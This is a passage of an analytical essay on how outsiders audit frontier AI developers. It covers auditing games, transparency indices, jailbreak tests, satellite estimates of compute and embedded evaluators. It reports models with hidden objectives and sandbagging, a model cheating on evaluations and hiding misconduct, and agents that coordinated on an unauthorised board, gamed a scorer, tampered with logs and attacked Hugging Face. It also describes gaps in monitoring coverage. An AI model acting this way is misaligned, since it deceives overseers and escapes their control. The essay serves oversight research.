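Even an independent auditor looking in the right place may lack the access or skill to find a problem. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a language model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often auditors find it, which they could not do with a commercial model whose flaws are unknown.

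Anthropic's Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published an early example in 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that rates answers during training, even where its scoring was mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

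This is weak evidence about access, because only one team had restricted access. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The design also shares a limitation with the first Gujarat experiment, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the comparison cannot show whether either alone would have been enough. Finally, the teams all audited the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often they would have raised a false alarm about a model without one.

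In UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers brought those models up to their full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training was poor evidence of sandbagging.

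This ambiguity may not matter to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one whatever the reason. But the evaluator must be able to train the model, or have the developer train it under supervision, and an ordinary user of a closed model usually lacks this access.

The largest of these testbeds, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models admits to its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an autonomous AI auditor different sets of tools, which let them compare the tools far more systematically than is possible with four human teams.

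The most effective tools used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. These tools mainly require permission to send many prompts, so a team without the weights might do much better with them than the fourth team did in the 2025 game. Greater access still gives an auditor more ways to catch a problem and a better chance of explaining its cause, but these games do not establish a minimum level of access that every audit needs.

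Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success varied greatly with how the models had acquired their behaviours and how thoroughly they had learned not to confess. So an evaluator has no single detection rate to use in calculating how much a clean report should reassure. An evaluator might catch 80% of one kind of flaw and 20% of another. A good record on flaws that researchers planted also may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.

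### How AI developers differ from factories

In the first year of the audit experiment, 42 firms audited hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators, so a lottery would often send an evaluator back to a company it already knew, and might match it with a system outside its expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business, as an evaluator of a company's internal AI systems certainly would. The lottery probably mattered less than the rule that plants could not choose or dismiss their auditors. A public body could achieve much the same by appointing evaluators for fixed terms.

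Evaluators may have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, because customers and officials can more easily remember which one missed a problem. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated audit markets give better incentives in this respect, but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reporting reliable without oversight.

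Measurement is a greater obstacle. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants, and the law set a numerical limit for each. Two competent teams visiting within a few days of each other could be expected to get similar readings. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model is inclined to deceive people, so two of them may work honestly and reach different conclusions. Paying them for agreeing with a back-check would encourage them to use the same methods and make the same mistakes.

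Some claims about AI are closer to the pollution case. Back-checks would suit many claims about security settings, logging and computing hardware, because a second evaluator can repeat the test and should get the same answer. For claims about a model's behaviour, auditing games can partly substitute for back-checks. A public body could occasionally give evaluators models with known flaws, mixed with unflawed ones, and see how many they identified correctly. This would test their skill and false-alarm rate, but not whether they would report a real flaw in a model from a company they depended on.

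Tests can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could have run its pollution controls just for the day. The back-checkers dealt with this by arriving unannounced. Surprise may not be enough with a language model, which might recognise a test from its contents. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic or study records of the model's ordinary work, though those records usually belong to the developer.

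## Evidence gathered from outside the company

Outsiders can learn some things about a developer without its permission. They can read the documents it publishes, test the models it sells, photograph its data centres by satellite, and compare its conduct with its promises. A developer has less leverage over people who work this way because it has no contract with them that it could end, but they can only gather evidence that is available outside the company.

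### Scoring published documents

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant decline from the year before. Changes to the index may explain part of the decline. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies, including xAI and the image generator company Midjourney, which each scored 14. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

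Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. If the unravelling argument held in this industry, both companies would have a reason to publish. HAI concludes instead that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

Anyone can check a score like this by looking for the same documents, which also makes conflicts of interest easier to manage. Kevin Klyman, one of the authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the team had finalised the scores by then and that another author reviewed his contributions. But the index measures disclosure, so a company could gain points by frankly describing weak safeguards and lose them by keeping strong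 ones secret.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety practices themselves. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hopes public grades will put pressure on companies. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read a file on each company containing public documents, benchmark results and the company's answers to a survey. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators and gives a letter grade for every domain. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

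The table shows the overall results and the grades in two of the domains. Existential safety roughly measures whether a company has a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
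| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but a C+ begins at 2.3, so a slightly different panel might have left its grade unchanged. Some reviewers also campaign on AI policy, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that advocates regulation.

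The companies that share the most information also have the highest overall grades. This may be because careful companies tend to be open, or because reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. In addition, 10 of the 37 indicators concern information sharing itself, so we can't tell from the grades how much of the pattern reflects safer practice.

The reviewers used evidence from up to 3 June 2026. The Anthropic break-ins had begun by then, but the reviewers could hardly have known about them because Anthropic itself had not noticed. Anthropic received the highest overall grade. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

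Low grades can be more informative than high ones, at least when they are given for a missing document. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, which any reader can confirm. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Readers can check this by comparing the old and new versions of each company's policy.

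### Testing released models

A researcher with an ordinary account can test some claims about safeguards directly, because one successful attack disproves a claim that the safeguards block all attacks of a given kind, though finding one may take many attempts. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, describes a test by UK AISI, which had early access. In about ten hours, the testers developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with many different forbidden requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, it worked on about 78% of a set of hacking requests that OpenAI supplied.

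If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 0.75%, since 1 − (1 − 0.0075)²⁰⁰ is about 78%. A researcher who used the same jailbreak but stopped after ten attempts would have had about a 7% chance of seeing it work, and would probably have concluded that the safeguards held. These figures are rough because some requests are easier than others.

Outside tests of capability may also measure the wrong model. OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model, so a researcher testing how well GPT-5.3-Codex can hack might partly be measuring that model instead. Developers can also change the model behind a product's name. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's February 2026 update to a reasoning mode called Deep Think. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, while the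 earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog called the Midas Project, infers that Deep Think users had been on the new model all along. That may be right, but a test score can't show which model produced it, so checking the inference would take other evidence, such as Google's deployment records.

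Even a perfect test of a released model would provide little evidence about internal deployment, because the company may be using a newer model internally, with different tools and fewer restrictions. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. If so, a researcher who found that the public version refused to hack anyone would have learned almost nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

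Victims can sometimes provide better evidence about internal conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Victims are an unreliable source, though, because they may notice nothing, as happened in the Anthropic break-ins.

### Legal risks and safe harbours

Researchers who test safeguards can lose their accounts. OpenAI forbids users of its models to carry out cyber activity that harms others or exceeds their authority, "even if framed as testing, research, or automation". Users who often make high-risk requests to GPT-5.3-Codex have to verify their identity, and those who frequently seek help with harmful actions can lose access. These restrictions are reasonable because OpenAI can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. But anyone repeating UK AISI's test without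 special permission would have to send the same forbidden requests hundreds of times.

A developer could also sue a researcher for breaking its terms of use. Researchers in the United States worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act too, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it applies less clearly to testing whether a model deceives its users than to looking for an ordinary security hole.

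Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to promise not to take legal action against people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts for that research. The promise about accounts is harder to keep without also protecting criminals, so somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. A developer could use that decision to exclude its critics, so a university or another outside body could do the vetting instead.

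*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw in an AI system. Software companies have long had procedures for this, under which the researcher usually reports the flaw privately and the company gets time to fix it before publication. For AI, the paper proposes a standard report that would let others reproduce the flaw, disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Dated, reproducible reports would also preserve evidence of a flaw after the developer has fixed it.

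Developers already run some bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. OpenAI lists its own programme in its report as one reason it considers the remaining risk from undiscovered jailbreaks acceptable. These programmes are useful, but the company running a bounty decides which flaws qualify and can change the terms. A government could put a safe harbour into law, which would protect researchers even if a developer did not want their research published.

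### Measuring data centres from the air

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which give off so much heat that data centres need cooling equipment large enough to see from orbit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a site's computing power from this equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that staff find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research. They then study commercial satellite images and any permits and company statements they can find, and use models to estimate the site's power, computing capacity and cost.

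TechSpot reports that the team identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. The team's cooling model uses the number and diameter of the fans and the area each unit covers. The researchers warn that an estimate can vary by up to a factor of two depending on how fast the fans run, which a photograph doesn't show.

Suppose a site has 100 cooling units and each removes 2 megawatts of heat at a typical fan speed (all figures here are invented). Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the computers draw about 200 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment use 2 kilowatts, the site has room for about 100,000 chips. If uncertainty about fan speed puts the true power between 140 and 280 megawatts, the site could hold between 70,000 and 140,000 chips.

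Suppose also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of this capacity. In 90 days, 100,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The uncertainty about fan speed gives a range from 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶, and errors in the assumptions about the chips would widen this range.

Even an estimate this rough is enough to answer some questions. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the site in the example could probably train such a model in three months. A developer that claimed to have only 10,000 chips there would almost certainly be wrong. But the images would not be enough to tell whether the developer had 20% more computing power than it declared. Permits may narrow the range if they state how much electricity the site can receive. Meter readings would narrow it further, and a government is better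 placed than a nonprofit to demand them.

None of this evidence shows what the chips are used for. Epoch AI notes that the data centres in its database may be used for experiments, for training or for running finished models, and that the buildings at one site may not be networked together. The method can therefore check claims about the scale of a developer's computing, but not whether the developer has stopped training a particular model. A developer can also rent chips elsewhere, so the completeness problem applies here too.

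Other researchers would also have some trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method lacks detailed instructions for analysing the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies instead of publishing it. Still, satellite imaging does not require anyone's consent, so it can cover countries that would refuse to admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger, China.

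### Comparing promises with conduct

The Midas Project tracks developers' safety policies and looks for cases where a company has changed or broken them. Some cases can be identified mostly by comparing two numbers. According to Gallagher, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

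The Midas Project's best-known case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, where a model deceives people, sabotages research or otherwise works against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Doing so would violate California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation within a week of the model's release.

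Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own safety report. In it, OpenAI said it monitored models inside the company by checking their work only afterwards, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", since it could be read as requiring the safeguards before internal use for every model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said it had meant only those models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed.

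Outsiders can judge the dispute over the wording for themselves. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which, like the Midas Project, had received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same view. OpenAI's concession that readers could take the text the critics' way also counts somewhat against the company, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can explain after a release what the promise meant.

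It is harder to say whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It reported that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that CAISI saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. But the testing firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Without a threshold, these findings do not settle whether the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards.

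The most telling evidence is probably inside OpenAI, which wrote in its report that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The allegation would be much stronger if internal messages showed that staff had read the framework as the critics did until the rule threatened to delay a release. But if staff had always read it the other way, the messages would give OpenAI a good defence against the charge that it reinterpreted the rule for convenience. The state could demand those messages, but the Midas Project could not.

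The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. An investigator may need that secrecy, but it meant the public could not tell whether the state had followed up the lead. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

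The state acted publicly only after that attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena around the start of October, and the state sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Because the suit centres on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, it may never settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

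The investigation produced information that no watchdog could have found alone. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI supplied little else beyond public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports on the incident. No court has ruled on the claims. The Attorney General's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

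Civil society groups can also go to court themselves. Four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the same unfair competition law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), draws on news reports to describe several incidents. If the case goes far enough, the court could order the companies to hand over internal documents. But private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the Attorney General, have to show that they lost money or property.

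Even with full access to a company's records, a watchdog or a state can enforce only specific promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says this framework sets out levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards, while Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. She wants an expert body outside the companies to write minimum standards. Dean Ball, a policy writer she quotes for the opposing view, thinks the law's flexibility may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to specify the details. Both could be right, but as long as developers write their own rules, penalties for breaking those rules give them a reason to commit to less.

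## Evidence from evaluators admitted into the company

The Midas Project cannot see the internal OpenAI messages that might settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers do admit some outside evaluators, who can learn things that no watchdog could. But the developer usually has a say in what these evaluators examine, see and publish, so readers need to know the terms of access to judge a finding.

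METR has carried out much of this work. It takes no payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It partnered with a developer on most of the evaluations it lists. The exceptions are its evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Admitting an evaluator can help a developer that has a good safety case but can't publish the evidence for it. Apollo Research argues that an independent third party can examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible. Readers must then trust that the evaluator saw enough evidence and was free to say whether it had.

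In an early version of this arrangement, Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR (2025) reviewed it. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions, asked for more evidence, and judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance. Such a reviewer can find gaps in the developer's argument but is less likely to notice dangers the developer left out.

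### METR's review of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning it writes before answering). The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR added its own tests and public sources.

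METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on motive included real misbehaviour, and The Decoder notes that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

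None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise its own information. Until it had approved the use of that information, it could also leave the project without any announcement. The report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left, so silence is ambiguous, as it is in Dye's model. The option to leave also gave the companies that stayed some leverage, because METR would have lost part of its study if one had left.

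METR says openly that the need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It promised to mention redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without mention. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each decision can be defended by itself, but together they are much what one would expect from an evaluator that values its future access.

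### GPT-5.6 Sol and the right to approve

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without its usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to some of the questions from the four-company review.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The measurement failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by obtaining answers it was not supposed to see. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

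| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's independent judgement on one of the most important questions therefore depended partly on data from the company it was evaluating.

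OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Such an understanding matters most when the company dislikes a conclusion, which had not happened here. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

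METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught some incidents, which OpenAI then shared. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. If later models misbehaved less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. On this view, a clean record could mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct. METR said that ordinary pre-release tests could not show which, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research makes a similar argument about evaluation awareness, since a deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

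The reassuring half of METR's argument seems weaker. If a company catches misconduct that a model barely hides, that is weak evidence that it would catch misconduct the model hides well. The argument also depends on how much of the company's activity the monitors cover. METR had OpenAI's account of its monitoring but had not yet examined the system.

### The Hugging Face investigation

About two weeks after that evaluation appeared, OpenAI lost control of agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found an unauthorised shared message board. FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces part of the outside investigators' report, states that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of the agents later took part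 in the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, describe their attempt to establish independently what the agents did. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises, but the investigation changed that explanation. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, writes that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. He writes that they then spent days working together to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. If this is right, storing the solutions more securely would not have helped much, because the agents were trying to mislead whatever checked their work.

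OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 7 to 13 July, which mostly excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also could not experiment on the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed even to its own researchers. METR had argued in July that such an investigation should establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced it. Without access to the model, the team could describe what the agents did and wrote, but could hardly test why they did it.

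The plan allowed two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The investigators had noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, but the evidence depended on its willingness to do so.

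They also had far too much to read. Reading one message a minute for eight hours a day, the three of them would have covered 8,640 messages in the six days, about 12% of the total, and none of the agents' much longer transcripts. So they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said afterwards that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These AI agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. An evaluator that uses a developer's model to investigate that developer's models risks missing whatever the model misses or excuses. Evaluators could check for this by using another company's model for some of the reading, if the developer allowed it.

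OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They and their organisations revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, whereas METR had reported no change of tone in June. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and cut. That concern is reasonable for a nonprofit that cannot enter a company on its own authority, but it means readers can trust the stated findings more than the emphasis the report gives them.

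### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood looked at the monitoring itself in their pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. Their two researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

METR's evaluators found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for many of their actions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring.

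Coverage like that would be good enough to catch ordinary faults. If a fault occurred independently in five sessions and the monitors covered 75% of sessions, the chance that they missed all five would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. But an agent trying to avoid the monitors might find the gaps and act only there, which would make the average coverage almost useless for estimating the risk.

The pilot therefore supplied what METR's June evaluation had lacked. In June METR had listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring as one of several good signs about the company. According to the state of California, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face in July. By mid-August two people with access to the code had found specific faults in the monitoring system, and their findings were much more useful than a company's answers to a questionnaire. It would be unfair to infer that the monitoring could have prevented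 the attack, because OpenAI was expanding it at the time and the researchers assessed it only as it stood on or before 21 July.

The public learned less from the pilot than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a private 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose whether it had. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the summary was short by design or because OpenAI cut it heavily. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. An agreement could require that the failed tests be repeated, which would be one of the least demanding checks in the field.

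METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. According to METR's *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. These are only two cases, but in both a very small team found faults in a few weeks that the developer's own staff had missed.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, with the Hugging Face attack still in the news, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI issued a statement supporting editorial independence.

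Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers nearly everything the evaluator learned inside the company, a right to redact can let the company block publication of the findings.

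The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But being watched would discourage staff from speaking openly, and a ban on working for two companies would be a serious limitation in a field with so few specialists. Apollo argues that outside evaluators are valuable partly because they can spread their expertise over several developers.

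Evaluators had meanwhile published an open letter asking, at a minimum, for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had become more open by the time it announced its terms on 15 October, according to a person familiar with the talks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

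METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This is a clear improvement on the OpenAI pilot, because a company is probably less likely to stretch a category if it knows the evaluator can object publicly. The exclusion of architecture could still be a problem, since a model's design may affect how much of its reasoning anyone can read. One of Reuters' sources says more generally that what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

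METR is the only evaluator on the top tier. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on this tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

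A probationary tier is understandable, because a new evaluator might mishandle secrets or misunderstand what it sees. But an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to please the company if the company decides who gets promoted. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by letting someone else decide, or by setting the requirements for promotion in advance.

Infobae notes that Anthropic likened the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputed the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026). He said big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of practice, while six people at a frontier developer would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison also fails because a bank, unlike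 Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave.

METR has since published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in October and one on automated research in November. Google took part in METR's four-company review, which METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) also lists Google among the companies that committed to independent evaluations by signing the White House Accord.

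### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover separate pieces of work. Apollo's is the one with the most detailed public terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, which comes to roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developer's intentions.
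2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

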